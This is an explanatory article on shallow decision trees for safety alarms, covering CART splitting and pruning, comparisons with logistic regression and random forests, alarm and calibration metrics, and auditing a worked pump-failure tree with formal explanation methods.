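# Small decision trees for safety decisions: what they make checkable and what accuracy they cost

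## What is a shallow decision tree, and what does it compete with?

A decision tree is a predictive model that sorts cases by a sequence of yes-or-no questions. Each question, or split, usually compares one measured quantity (a feature) with a threshold, such as whether a patient is older than 62. The answers lead each case to an end point, called a leaf, and all cases in the same leaf get the same prediction. The depth of a tree is the largest number of splits on any path from the top to a leaf. A tree of depth two to five is shallow. It has at most 32 leaves, usually far fewer, so a person can read all of it. Shallow trees are attractive where a missed or false alarm can have serious consequences, because someone can review the whole rule before relying on it. Their usual competitors are logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and the random forest,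 which averages the predictions of many large trees. Both often predict better than a single small tree.

Penn State's course notes *Tree-based Methods* include a tree that predicts which patients will die within 30 days, from data that staff collected in the first 24 hours. The tree classifies patients as high risk if their lowest systolic blood pressure in that time was 91 or less. If it was above 91, patients aged 62.5 or younger are classified as low risk. For older patients, the prediction depends on whether they had sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat. The tree uses only three of the 19 measurements recorded for each patient, and it needs only blood pressure for patients at 91 or less.

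### A pump monitor

Suppose a plant has records of 100,000 cases, each covering one pump for one week, and in 500 of these cases the pump failed the following week. The plant wants an alarm before a pump fails. For each case it has sensor readings of vibration, temperature and pressure, which it uses in a decision tree of depth two. The tree first separates low from high vibration. It then splits the low-vibration cases by temperature and the high-vibration cases by pressure, which gives four leaves.

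| Leaf | Cases | Failures | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low vibration, normal temperature | 80,000 | 40 | 0.05% |
| Low vibration, high temperature | 15,000 | 60 | 0.4% |
| High vibration, normal pressure | 4,000 | 120 | 3% |
| High vibration, low pressure | 1,000 | 280 | 28% |

The share in the last column is also the tree's predicted probability. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, a manual page for a widely used Python library, defines this probability as the fraction of training cases in the leaf that belong to the class. Every pump with high vibration and low pressure therefore gets a predicted risk of 28%, whether its vibration is just over the threshold or far above it.

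*Interpretable statistical feature engineering for early disruption prediction* (2026) describes a real monitor of this kind. It applies a decision tree to signals from ADITYA, a tokamak (a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field). The tree finds the measurements that give early warning of a disruption, the sudden collapse of the plasma. The paper cites the tree's transparent structure as a reason for using it.

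### How CART grows a tree

The standard procedure for building a decision tree is CART, short for classification and regression trees, which Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone set out in a 1984 book of that name. It starts with all the cases in one group, or node. It then scores the split at every threshold of every feature, keeps the best one, and repeats the search in each of the two new nodes. The number of candidate splits is finite because all thresholds between the same two neighboring observed values divide the data the same way, so a sensor with 1,000 distinct readings gives 999 candidates.

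The score measures how mixed the outcomes are on either side of the split. *CART-ELC* (2025) calls the Gini criterion the most popular choice. For a node in which a share $p_k$ of the cases belongs to class $k$, the Gini impurity is

$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

and with two classes, failure (share $p$) and no failure, this comes to $2p(1-p)$. It is the chance that two cases drawn at random from the node, with replacement, have different outcomes. It equals zero when all cases in the node are alike and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the node is half failures. The value of a split is the drop in impurity from the parent node to its two children, with each child weighted by its share of the parent's cases:

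$$\Delta G = G_{\text{parent}} - \frac{n_L}{n}\,G_L - \frac{n_R}{n}\,G_R.$$

In the pump data the top node has $p = 0.005$, so its impurity is 2 × 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.00995. The vibration split sends 95,000 cases with 100 failures to one side, where the impurity is 0.0021, and 5,000 cases with 400 failures to the other, where it is 2 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.1472. The weighted average is 0.95 × 0.0021 + 0.05 × 0.1472 = 0.00936, so the split lowers the impurity by 0.00059.

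That number is useful mainly for comparing candidate splits. Suppose a split on temperature at the top of the tree would put 18,000 cases with 300 failures on the hot side and 82,000 cases with 200 failures on the other. The same calculation gives a drop of 0.00006, a tenth of the drop for vibration, so CART splits on vibration.

Within the high-vibration node, the pressure split lowers the impurity from 0.1472 to 0.1272. The node holds 5% of all cases, so the gain for the whole tree is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0010. This is more than the vibration split achieved, although the vibration split had to come first. CART is greedy, meaning that it picks each split for its immediate gain and never revises earlier splits. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) points out that such choices can produce a tree that is worse than the best one. Finding the best tree is computationally hard,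 so most software uses the greedy method, though some newer methods search for the best small tree.

Greedy search also makes it hard to know when to stop splitting. *Learned Look-Ahead Splitting Rule for CART* (2026) lists the common stopping rules: a maximum depth, a minimum number of cases in a leaf, or a minimum gain per split. A minimum gain can end the search too early. If the plant's engineers had required a gain of 0.0008, the search would have stopped at the top node, because the vibration split gains only 0.00059, and it would never have reached the more valuable pressure split beneath.

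CART grows a tree that is far too large and then cuts it back, which is called pruning. Penn State shows the effect on a simulated task, recognizing digits on a faulty calculator display with seven light bars. The full tree had 71 leaves and made no errors on the 200 training cases, but it misclassified 42% of 5,000 new ones because it had fit random quirks of the training data, which is called overfitting. Pruned to ten leaves, the tree misclassified 29% of the training cases and 30% of the new ones, close to the 26% that even the best possible rule would get wrong. Further pruning raised the error again, to 61% at five leaves.

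To decide which branches go, CART adds a charge for size. It looks for the subtree $T$ that minimizes

$$R_\alpha(T) = R(T) + \alpha\,|\text{leaves}|,$$

where $R(T)$ is the tree's error on the training data and $\alpha$ is the price of one more leaf. The analyst usually sets $\alpha$ by cross-validation, that is, by holding out parts of the data in turn and seeing which price predicts them best.

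When failures are rare, the result of pruning depends heavily on the choice of $R(T)$. The traditional choice is the misclassification rate, with each leaf predicting its more common outcome. No leaf in the pump tree consists mostly of failures, so all four predict "no failure", as does a tree with no splits. Both trees are wrong in 0.5% of cases, so pruning on error removes every split (a first hint that plain accuracy misleads when events are rare). scikit-learn instead uses the weighted impurity of the leaves, which keeps the vibration and pressure splits at any penalty per leaf below about 0.0008. The temperature split lowers the total impurity by only 0.000003 and is the first to be removed, even though it separates pumps whose risks differ by a factor of eight. The plant has to decide whether that split is worth keeping, because the Gini index can't determine this.

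### Logistic regression and random forests

Logistic regression uses the same three readings in a different way. It multiplies each one by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the sum $z$ into a probability:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_3x_3.$$

Fitting sets the weights to the values that make the observed outcomes most likely. For example, if the readings are in standard deviations from normal, the fitted sum might be $z = -6 + 1.5 \times \text{vibration} + 0.8 \times \text{temperature} - 1.0 \times \text{pressure}$. A pump with vibration at 2, temperature at 1 and pressure at −1 then has $z = -1.2$ and a predicted risk of 23%. If its vibration rises to 2.1, the predicted risk rises to 26%. The tree's prediction would change only if the reading crossed a threshold.

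The two models also draw different boundaries between high and low risk. A tree splits on one feature at a time, so its boundaries run parallel to the axes, whereas logistic regression draws a single line or plane that can slope. When risk depends on the sum of two readings, a tree needs many splits to approximate that slope. A tree does better when a reading matters only in certain circumstances. In the pump tree, pressure matters only when vibration is high. In a plain logistic regression, a given fall in pressure adds the same amount to $z$ for every pump, unless the analyst anticipates the combination and adds it as a separate feature.

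A random forest combines many decision trees. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) grew each tree on a fresh sample of the training cases, drawn with replacement, which leaves out about a third of them. He considered only a small random group of features for each split, often just one or two, and did not prune. The trees, usually 100 of them, then voted on the prediction. scikit-learn instead averages the probabilities from the trees' leaves. Each tree overfits in its own way, so many of the errors cancel when the trees are combined. On a diabetes data set with 768 cases and eight features, Breiman found that the forest misclassified 24.2% of the test cases and its individual trees 33.1%. One carefully pruned tree would probably have done better than these unpruned, partly random ones, so the comparison slightly overstates the forest's advantage. The drawback of the forest is that its prediction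 for a single pump comes from 100 large trees.

### Measuring an alarm

Any of these models can serve as an alarm once someone decides which predictions should set it off. For the pump tree, the plant could choose only the leaf with high vibration and low pressure, or add more leaves in order of risk.

| Leaves that trigger the alarm | Alarms | Failures caught | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
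|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High vibration with low pressure | 1,000 | 280 | 56% | 99.3% | 28% |
| All high vibration | 5,000 | 400 | 80% | 95.4% | 8% |
| All high vibration, and low vibration with high temperature | 20,000 | 460 | 92% | 80.4% | 2.3% |

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that set off the alarm, which is 280 of 500 in the first row. Specificity is the share of uneventful cases that do not set it off. Precision, called positive predictive value in medical papers, is the share of alarms that precede a real failure. In the second row, the plant catches 120 more failures than in the first but also gets 3,880 more false alarms.

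Specificity is the easiest of the three to misread. Even at a specificity of 95.4%, most alarms here are false, because 4.6% of the 99,500 uneventful cases produce about 4,600 false alarms, compared with 400 true ones.

Two further measures describe the model across all possible alarm settings. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-failure, with ties counted as half. It equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of non-failures that trigger false alarms. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the pump tree, a failure in the riskiest leaf has a higher predicted risk than the 98,780 non-failures in the other three leaves and the same risk as the 720 in its own, which gives it a score of 99.6%. Failures in the other leaves score 97.3%, 87.9%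 and 40.2%, in falling order of risk. The average, weighted by the number of failures in each leaf, is the tree's ROC-AUC of 0.93.

PR-AUC summarizes precision over all levels of sensitivity. One common way to compute it is to multiply the sensitivity gained at each setting by the precision there and add up the products. For the pump tree this is 0.56 × 0.28 + 0.24 × 0.08 + 0.12 × 0.023 + 0.08 × 0.005, or about 0.18, where the last term is for an alarm on every case. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) notes that a model without predictive ability scores 0.5 on ROC-AUC, but on PR-AUC it scores the event rate, which is 0.005 here. The tree's 0.18 is therefore 36 times the chance level, but far below the maximum of 1.

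The same tree thus has a ROC-AUC of 0.93 and a PR-AUC of 0.18. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead when non-events far outnumber events, because readers mistake high specificity for reliability. They recommend precision-recall plots instead. However, different programs compute PR-AUC differently. Joining the pump tree's points with straight lines gives 0.21 instead of 0.18, even though precision does not change linearly between settings. *Precrec*, which introduces software for such curves, warns that some evaluation tools neglect details of the calculation. These differences especially affect a tree with four leaves because its points are so far apart.

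Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and none of these measures captures it. A tree is automatically calibrated on its own training data, because its predictions are the frequencies observed there, but it may not be calibrated on new data. Suppose that better maintenance halves the failures in every leaf. The order of the leaves stays the same, sensitivity stays at 56% or 80%, and ROC-AUC hardly changes. But the true risk in the worst leaf falls from 28% to 14%, so anyone who schedules repairs using the tree's prediction of 28% will schedule too many. Papers often leave calibration out. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63% of models came with a measure of how well they separate events from non-events, and 36% with a measure of calibration.

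### Three settings or a continuous score

The pump tree has four leaves, each with the alarm on or off, which allows 16 combinations. The table above shows only three because the rest are either never optimal or ignore the tree's readings by always or never sounding the alarm. Ferri, Flach and Hernández-Orallo (2002) proved in *Learning Decision Trees Using the Area Under the ROC Curve* that for a tree with $n$ leaves and two classes, at most $n + 1$ of the $2^n$ combinations are ever optimal, however one weighs missed alarms against false ones. To find them, one ranks the leaves by risk and switches them on one at a time, riskiest first. This gives five combinations for the pump tree, including the two that always or never sound the alarm.

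If a missed failure costs $c$ times as much as a false alarm, an alarm is worthwhile in every leaf where the share of failures is above $1/(1+c)$. As $c$ rises, the alarm should therefore extend to more leaves in order of risk, starting with the riskiest. With the pump figures, it should cover only the riskiest leaf when $c$ is between about 2.6 and 32, all high-vibration cases when $c$ is between 32 and 249, and the hot low-vibration cases as well when $c$ is between 249 and 1,999. If the alarm covered the 28% and 0.4% leaves but skipped the 3% leaf, the plant would catch 340 failures with 16,000 alarms, when 5,000 alarms could have caught 400.

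The coarseness is a nuisance when the plant's capacity falls between two settings. Suppose the maintenance crew can inspect 2,000 pumps. The riskiest leaf holds 1,000, and the next leaf holds 4,000, all with the same predicted risk. The tree offers no better way to choose the other 1,000 than picking at random from that second leaf, which on average finds 30 more failures and brings sensitivity to 62%.

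Logistic regression gives nearly every combination of readings its own probability, so the crew can sort the pumps and take exactly the top 2,000. A forest of 100 voting trees has up to 101 different scores (0 to 100 votes), and one that averages its trees' probabilities can have more. A finer score helps only if it ranks the pumps correctly. If the 4,000 pumps in the 3% leaf all share the same risk, sorting them is no better than picking at random. But if their risk runs from 1% to 10%, a crew using a model that ranks them correctly will catch failures that a crew using the tree misses.

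A deeper tree narrows the gap. At depth five, it can have 32 leaves and so 31 useful settings. But each leaf then holds fewer than 16 of the 500 failures on average, so the risk estimates used to rank the leaves become unreliable.

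## What can an auditor check more easily in a small tree than in a forest?

A small tree gives coarser scores than a forest, but it gives the plant a rule that a person can read in full. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions call for models of this sort. The usual alternative is to train a black box, a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret, and then fit a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin objects that the explanation may not match what the black box does. She also holds that readable models need not be less accurate, which is a separate question with its own evidence. Her case for readable models includes claims about faithfulness, finding errors and accountability, and a reader can accept some of these and reject others.

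An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computes. Rudin argues that a second model can never be completely faithful, because if it matched the black box everywhere, it could replace the black box. An explanation that matches the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are. Even a second model that matches every prediction may compute them from different variables. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the outputs of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The linear model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never uses it.

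This reasoning is sound for explanations that approximate the whole model, but it does not apply to exact statements about part of its behavior, such as "this forest sounds the alarm whenever vibration and pressure have these values". Such statements can be true without exception, and software can now compute them for many forests.

When a black box with a separate explanation model makes an odd prediction, the analyst has to troubleshoot both models. A readable model can also expose faults in the data. Rudin reports that on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, interpreting the models led the team to correct the data set and discover false assumptions about how the data had arisen. Rudin also gives the example of typing errors in COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries per person. If 1% of entries contain a mistake, most forms contain at least one. With exactly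 130 entries, the share is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or 73%. This example supports using few inputs more than it supports using trees, since a forest that used only the plant's three readings would be just as safe from typing errors.

Rudin points out that companies can profit from a black box without being accountable for the quality of individual predictions. A legal right to an explanation does little to change this if the explanation doesn't have to be accurate. Rudin considers a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Either rule would also have to address secrecy, because an outside auditor would find a secret four-leaf tree as hard to check as a secret forest. According to Rudin,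 the documentation of COMPAS suggests that it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

### Auditing the pump tree

Suppose the plant does publish its tree, and that the thresholds are 7.1 millimeters per second for vibration, 80°C for temperature and 1.8 bar for inlet pressure. The alarm sounds only in the riskiest leaf. The auditor begins by writing out every leaf as a rule:

- Vibration up to 7.1 and temperature up to 80: risk 0.05%, no alarm.
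- Vibration up to 7.1 and temperature above 80: risk 0.4%, no alarm.
- Vibration above 7.1 and pressure above 1.8: risk 3%, no alarm.
- Vibration above 7.1 and pressure up to 1.8: risk 28%, alarm.

These four rules are the whole model. Any set of readings falls under exactly one of them, including readings that never occurred in the training data. An auditor can find a weakness by reading them. If a broken vibration sensor reports zero, the tree puts the pump in one of the two low-vibration leaves, and no pressure reading can then set off the alarm. The plant therefore needs a separate check for dead sensors.

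The auditor then takes the rules to an engineer. High vibration with low inlet pressure is a plausible danger sign, because low pressure lets vapor bubbles form in the liquid, and they shake and damage the pump when they collapse. The engineer can also see what the tree leaves out, such as a pump's age or a recent repair, and allow for it. Rudin notes that judges who use COMPAS are in a worse position, because the score ignores the seriousness of the current crime and many judges may not know this.

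A rule predicting fewer failures for hot low-vibration pumps than for cool ones would be more worrying. The likely reason for this pattern would be that crews already service hot pumps promptly. The rule would match the records, but if the plant relied on it and stopped servicing hot pumps, they would start to fail. A forest could learn the same pattern without it appearing in any single branch.

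The auditor can next check how many cases each leaf's risk estimate is based on. The alarm leaf's 28% comes from 280 failures in 1,000 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 31% if the cases are independent. The safest leaf has 80,000 cases but only 40 failures, so its interval is about 0.04% to 0.07%. A leaf with three failures in ten cases would show a similar risk to the alarm leaf's, but its interval would run from 7% to 65%. The auditor should also check how many different pumps the cases came from. If a few dozen pumps supplied all 1,000 cases in the alarm leaf, the estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Because CART chose the splits to make the leaves differ on the training data, the auditor should run newer cases through the tree and count the failures in each leaf again.

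To test a threshold, the auditor moves it slightly and recounts the cases and failures on either side. If raising the pressure threshold from 1.8 to 1.9 bar doubled the alarms but caught hardly any more failures, the plant would have a good reason to keep the lower value and calibrate its gauges carefully. Thresholds also make the predicted risk jump. A cool pump with low pressure has a predicted risk of 0.05% at a vibration of 7.0 and 28% at 7.2, though the difference may be within the sensor's margin of error. The auditor can count the pumps whose readings are that close to the threshold and recommend measuring them again.

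Finally, suppose a supervisor disputes an alarm for a pump with a vibration of 7.4, a pressure of 1.7 bar and a temperature of 65. The path to that alarm checks only that vibration is above 7.1 and pressure is 1.8 bar or below. It doesn't use temperature, so the auditor has only two gauges to check. If the true pressure was 1.9 bar, the alarm was a mistake. If both readings were right, the alarm followed the rule, even if the pump then runs for months. In 72% of such cases, no failure follows within the week. With a forest of 100 trees, the auditor would have 100 paths to check for the same dispute.

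Each retrained tree needs a new audit, because small changes in the training data can produce a completely different tree. Rudin acknowledges that decision trees are often criticized for this instability but sees an advantage in it, because if many trees are equally accurate, experts can choose the one they find most interpretable.

### How the work grows with the model

A tree of depth $d$ has at most $2^d$ leaves and $2^d - 1$ splits, and each prediction takes at most $d$ questions. For a forest of $T$ such trees, each of these limits is $T$ times as large.

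| Model | Leaves, at most | Questions per prediction, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One tree of depth 3 | 8 | 3 |
| One tree of depth 5 | 32 | 5 |
| 500 trees of depth 10 | 512,000 | 5,000 |

At one minute per leaf, an auditor would need eight minutes to read the tree of depth three and about four years of full-time work to read a forest with 512,000 leaves. A real forest may have far fewer leaves than the maximum, since its trees stop growing when there are no more cases to separate.

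Reading every leaf in a forest is not enough to know its rules, because its prediction depends on how the leaves combine. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, list how large some forests become when software rewrites each one as an equivalent decision graph, which is like a tree except that branches can rejoin. One forest with only 15 trees and a total of 465 nodes became a graph of 33.9 million nodes. But on three simple data sets, forests of 100 trees and more than 2,800 nodes shrank to graphs of 46 nodes or fewer. The number of leaves therefore measures how much an auditor has to read, but it is only a rough guide to how complicated the forest's behavior is.

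### Sufficient explanations

The disputed alarm illustrates a more general idea. Vibration and pressure together were enough to settle the prediction, whatever the temperature. A set of features with this property is a sufficient explanation. Formally, let $\kappa$ be the model and $v$ the case in question. A set of features $A$ is sufficient if every possible case $x$ that has the same values as $v$ on those features gets the same prediction:

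$$\text{if } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in A, \text{ then } \kappa(x) = \kappa(v).$$

The set of all features is always sufficient, so the interesting explanations are the minimal ones, also called abductive explanations, from which no feature can be dropped. A decision can have several such explanations. In an example from Ji and Darwiche, a small tree classifies a patient as susceptible to a disease. The patient is over 55, is overweight and has blood type A. Age and blood type are sufficient for this result, and so are age and weight, but no single feature is.

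In a tree, the features on the path from the top to the leaf are always sufficient to determine the prediction, because any other case with the same values on those features reaches the same leaf. Each path in a tree of depth $d$ tests at most $d$ features, so every prediction has a sufficient explanation with at most $d$ features, even if the plant records 500 measurements for each pump. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, suggest that the most fundamental reason trees are interpretable may be that only a tiny part of the tree matters for any one case.

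Linear models do not limit the length of an explanation the way a shallow tree does. For example, a rule might count 99 yes-or-no warning signs and sound the alarm if at least 50 are present. When exactly 50 are present, a sufficient explanation has to include all of them, because if any one were left out, the count could fall to 49. Software can find such an explanation quickly, but it is 50 items long. A forest of 99 trees that each check a different sign and then vote computes the same rule, although every tree has a depth of one, so keeping a forest's trees shallow does not keep its explanations short. *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) notes that for linear models, forests and neural networks, the length of an explanation may grow in proportion to the number of features. It describes trees of small, bounded depth as the only commonly used family of models that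 avoids this.

Some less common models also have short explanations for their decisions, even when a tree computing the same rule would have to be deeper. Suppose an alarm sounds when at least three of five signs are present. Three signs are enough to explain any decision, because at least three are either present or absent. A tree needs a depth of five to compute this rule, because if the signs it checks alternate between present and absent, the outcome is undecided until the last one. Cooper and colleagues also prove that if every decision of a model with yes-or-no features has an explanation of at most $k$ features, a list of $2k^k$ explanations is enough to cover all its decisions. For $k = 3$ that is 54 explanations, however many features the model has.

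A large model can still give a short explanation for each decision. Rudin describes a credit model with hundreds of conditions, any one of which is a reason to refuse a loan. A rejected applicant needs to see only one condition that applies, such as a recent delinquency together with a high share of delinquent accounts. That may satisfy the applicant, but someone auditing the whole model must still read hundreds of conditions.

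### Redundant tests and inaccurate leaves

A path is always a sufficient explanation, but it may include unnecessary tests. Suppose a pump has high vibration and normal pressure. Its path to "no alarm" includes both readings, but normal pressure alone is enough, because the alarm sounds only when pressure is low. Reading the path as "no alarm, because vibration is high and pressure is normal" wrongly presents high vibration as a reason for no alarm, when it makes an alarm more likely.

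Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found that redundant tests are common. They trained trees on 67 public data sets with two programs, Interpretable AI and ITI. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees, which they limited to a depth of six, contained at least one redundant feature, as did 46.9% of the paths in the ITI trees. Even in textbook examples of depth two, one path in three had a redundant feature. In published trees built by algorithms that search for the best small tree, between 55% and 75% of the paths did.

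Some redundancy in a tree's paths is unavoidable. Suppose an alarm should sound if any one of $m$ signs is present. A tree has to check the signs one at a time, so the path that reaches the last sign lists $m - 1$ absent signs as well as the present one, although the present one alone is reason enough to sound the alarm. This is true for any order of checks.

A program can remedy this by going through the features on the path one at a time. It lets each feature take any value and checks whether a leaf with a different prediction is now reachable. If none is, it drops the feature. This took an average of only 0.06 seconds per tree for the trees from Interpretable AI.

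A path in a tree of depth three can contain at most two unnecessary conditions, and the reader can usually spot them. Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations, but this is too severe for such shallow trees. Redundancy is a much greater problem in deep trees. In one tree for thyroid data, five or six features were enough to explain the prediction from a path of length 40. Redundancy also depends on what one wants to explain. The pump's vibration is irrelevant to the alarm staying off, but it is needed to explain why the predicted risk is 3%. If all the leaves of a tree have different risks, every feature on a path is needed to explain the risk.

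A path can also give a reason that is short and faithful to the model but a poor guide to the world. Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2023), in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, show a tree for the COMPAS data in which one leaf contains defendants under 23 with up to three prior offenses. The tree predicts that they will reoffend within two years. On new data, 40% of them did not. A reader who sees only the rule would probably take it for something firmer. Nemecek and colleagues therefore propose to judge a tree by its leaf accuracy, which is the accuracy in its worst leaf:

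$$A_L(T) = \min_{\text{leaves } \ell} \frac{\text{cases in } \ell \text{ with the predicted outcome}}{\text{all cases in } \ell}.$$

Overall accuracy can hide large differences on this measure. On another data set, two trees had similar overall accuracy, but the worst leaf's predictions were correct 57.1% of the time in one and 86.5% in the other. Training trees of depth four to maximize leaf accuracy improved it by about seven percentage points on average over CART. This can reduce overall accuracy. On the COMPAS data, the resulting tree was about two points less accurate overall than a CART tree of the same depth.

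Leaf accuracy can be misleading for rare events. "No failure" is the more common outcome in every leaf of the pump tree, so every leaf predicts it. The leaf with a 28% failure risk is therefore the least accurate, at 72%, but it is also the most useful because it identifies the cases with the highest risk. The plant would learn more by checking whether each leaf's predicted risk matches the failure rate in new cases.

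### What formal tools can do with a forest

So far the comparison has assumed that a person reads the model. Several groups of researchers have shown that software can answer exact questions about forests that no person could read. For example, *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, a 2023 paper on such methods, states that logical solvers can analyze large tree ensembles efficiently.

*On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) translates the forest into logical constraints and passes them to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of values satisfies a set of constraints. To check whether vibration and pressure are sufficient for an alarm, the auditor fixes their values and uses the solver to search for a case in which the forest does not sound the alarm. If no such case exists, the two readings are sufficient. Repeating the test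 while freeing one feature at a time leads to a minimal explanation. In the paper's example, three trees of depth two vote on whether a patient has heart disease, and two of them vote yes. The method shows that blocked arteries and chest pain are sufficient for this result, whatever the patient's weight and circulation.

Izza and Marques-Silva prove that deciding whether a set of features is a minimal sufficient explanation for a forest is D^P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as NP-complete problems. No method is therefore likely to be fast for every forest, but their solver usually found an explanation in a fraction of a second for forests of realistic size. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) proposes weaker kinds of explanation that are easier to compute.

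Allowing exceptions can also shorten explanations. Blanc and colleagues define an approximate explanation, in which the chosen features settle the prediction for all but a small share of cases, and show that it can be much shorter than any exact one. Allowing exceptions is risky when alarms are rare. The pump tree sounds its alarm in 1% of the plant's cases. If the plant allowed exceptions in 1% of cases, an explanation of "no alarm" would need no features.

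Instead of answering one question at a time, Ji and Darwiche compile the entire forest into logical circuits, one for each class, that are true for exactly the cases the forest puts in that class. With two classes, they first write each tree as a formula that is true when the tree votes for the class, then feed these formulas into a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators that sorts its inputs. Each comparator takes two formulas and outputs "at least one is true" and "both are true", which moves the true ones toward the top. The output halfway down is then true exactly when at least half of the trees vote for the class. An output nearer the top would set a lower threshold, such as 20 votes out of 100. This would suit a plant that needs an alarm well before a majority of trees predict failure, although the experiments cover only ordinary voting.

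The size of forest that this method can handle depends on what the auditor wants from the circuit. Ji and Darwiche built plain circuits for forests of 1,000 trees of depth four on all 19 of their data sets, and the slowest took 323.9 seconds. A second type of circuit lets an auditor list every minimal sufficient explanation of a decision, but it takes much more computation. They built these for forests of 9 to 100 trees, also of depth four, with at least 50 trees on 12 of the 19 data sets. The slowest, for a forest of only 25 trees, took nearly 53 minutes per class. A hundred trees of depth four have at most 1,600 leaves, so these complete analyses covered forests much smaller than one with 512,000 leaves.

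There can be too many explanations for an auditor to read. On a data set with 34 features, a decision by a forest of 16 trees had 761 minimal sufficient explanations on average, while on several simpler data sets there were fewer than three. An auditor can also use the circuits to find how many features must change to reverse a decision, and on every data set the average was below two. This measure counts how many readings change but ignores how far they move, so a low average doesn't necessarily mean the decisions are fragile. An alarm from the pump tree also disappears if a single reading changes enough.

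With these tools, an auditor can check some properties of a forest. For example, they could use a solver to find out whether a rise in vibration can ever cancel an alarm, and the answer would hold for every possible set of readings. But someone has to think of the question first. An auditor reading the leaves of a small tree would find a rule that treats hot pumps as safer, even without looking for it. In a forest, they would probably miss the same pattern unless they thought to ask whether heat ever lowers the predicted risk.

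## Does using fewer features make a model easier to audit?

Using fewer features makes a model easier to audit because people can work out its predictions more accurately and have fewer inputs to define, measure and protect. But experiments have not shown that people make better decisions with such a model, and in three out of four experiments, people who could see inside a simple model were worse at correcting its large errors. A model can also use many features overall but only a few for any one decision, so it matters which of these is counted.

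### Three different counts

The pump tree has three features and three splits, and it uses two features for each decision. In other models these numbers can be far apart.

| Model | Features in the model | Features used for one decision, at most | Splits in the model, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump tree | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Tree of depth 5 with a new feature at every split | 31 | 5 | 31 |
| Tree of depth 5 that splits only on vibration | 1 | 1 | 31 |
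| 500 trees of depth 10 that use the plant's three readings | 3 | 3 | 511,500 |

The number of features that matters depends on the task. An auditor has to understand every feature and read every split to review the whole model, but needs only the features that led to a particular alarm to settle a dispute about it. The plant's technicians have to maintain every sensor that any branch of the model uses.

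A tree with few features can still have long paths. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) shows a tree with only two features in which one case passes through five splits and another through ten. Such paths are easier to summarize than they look, because repeated tests of one feature combine into a single range. For example, if a case passes tests that vibration is above 4, at most 9, and above 6, its vibration is above 6 and at most 9. A path that uses two features therefore reduces to at most two ranges.

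### Trees that use few features per decision

Souza, Cicalese and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, developed a way to grow trees with this in mind. They define the explanation size of a leaf as the number of different features on the path to it. For a whole tree $T$, they take the average

$$\text{expl}_{\text{avg}}(T) = \sum_{\text{leaves } \ell} w_\ell \cdot \text{expl}(\ell),$$

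where $w_\ell$ can be the share of cases that reach leaf $\ell$. The pump tree's average is 2, since every path tests two features.

Two trees of the same size can differ widely in how many features their rules use. Souza and colleagues compare two trees for electric motor data, both limited to a depth of four. In the CART tree, the rule for one large leaf requires feature 11 to be between −0.11 and 0.07, feature 9 to be above −0.01, and feature 10 to be at most 0.03. In the other tree, the rule for a leaf with the same prediction and about as many cases requires only that feature 11 be between −0.01 and 0.03.

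Their program is more likely to choose features that the path has already used. It first rules out splits that leave either side with too much sorting still to do. For each remaining split, it calculates the Gini impurity left after the split, multiplies it by 0.97 if the feature has already appeared on the path, and picks the split with the lowest result. In the pump tree's high-vibration node, the pressure split leaves an impurity of 0.1272 and a second vibration split leaves 0.130, so CART would choose pressure. The discount lowers the vibration split's score to 0.97 × 0.130 = 0.1261, so the program chooses vibration and the path still has only one feature.

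Souza and colleagues compared the program with CART on 20 public data sets, limiting both to a maximum depth of six. The program's decisions used an average of 2.93 different features, compared with 3.97 for CART, and its average accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 82.2%. For credit card defaults, the number of features per decision fell from 4.29 to 1.45 with no loss of accuracy. For poker hands, the number of features fell from 4.30 to 1.80, but accuracy also fell, from 55.0% to 52.9%. Accuracy differed by more than one percentage point on seven data sets, and CART was more accurate on four of them.

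They also prove that, among trees that classify all $n$ training cases correctly, at least one has both the smallest possible maximum explanation size and a depth of at most $2d + \log_2 n$, where $d$ is the smallest depth any such tree can have. This guarantee is too loose to help with shallow trees. With 1,000 cases and $d = 5$, it allows a depth of about 20.

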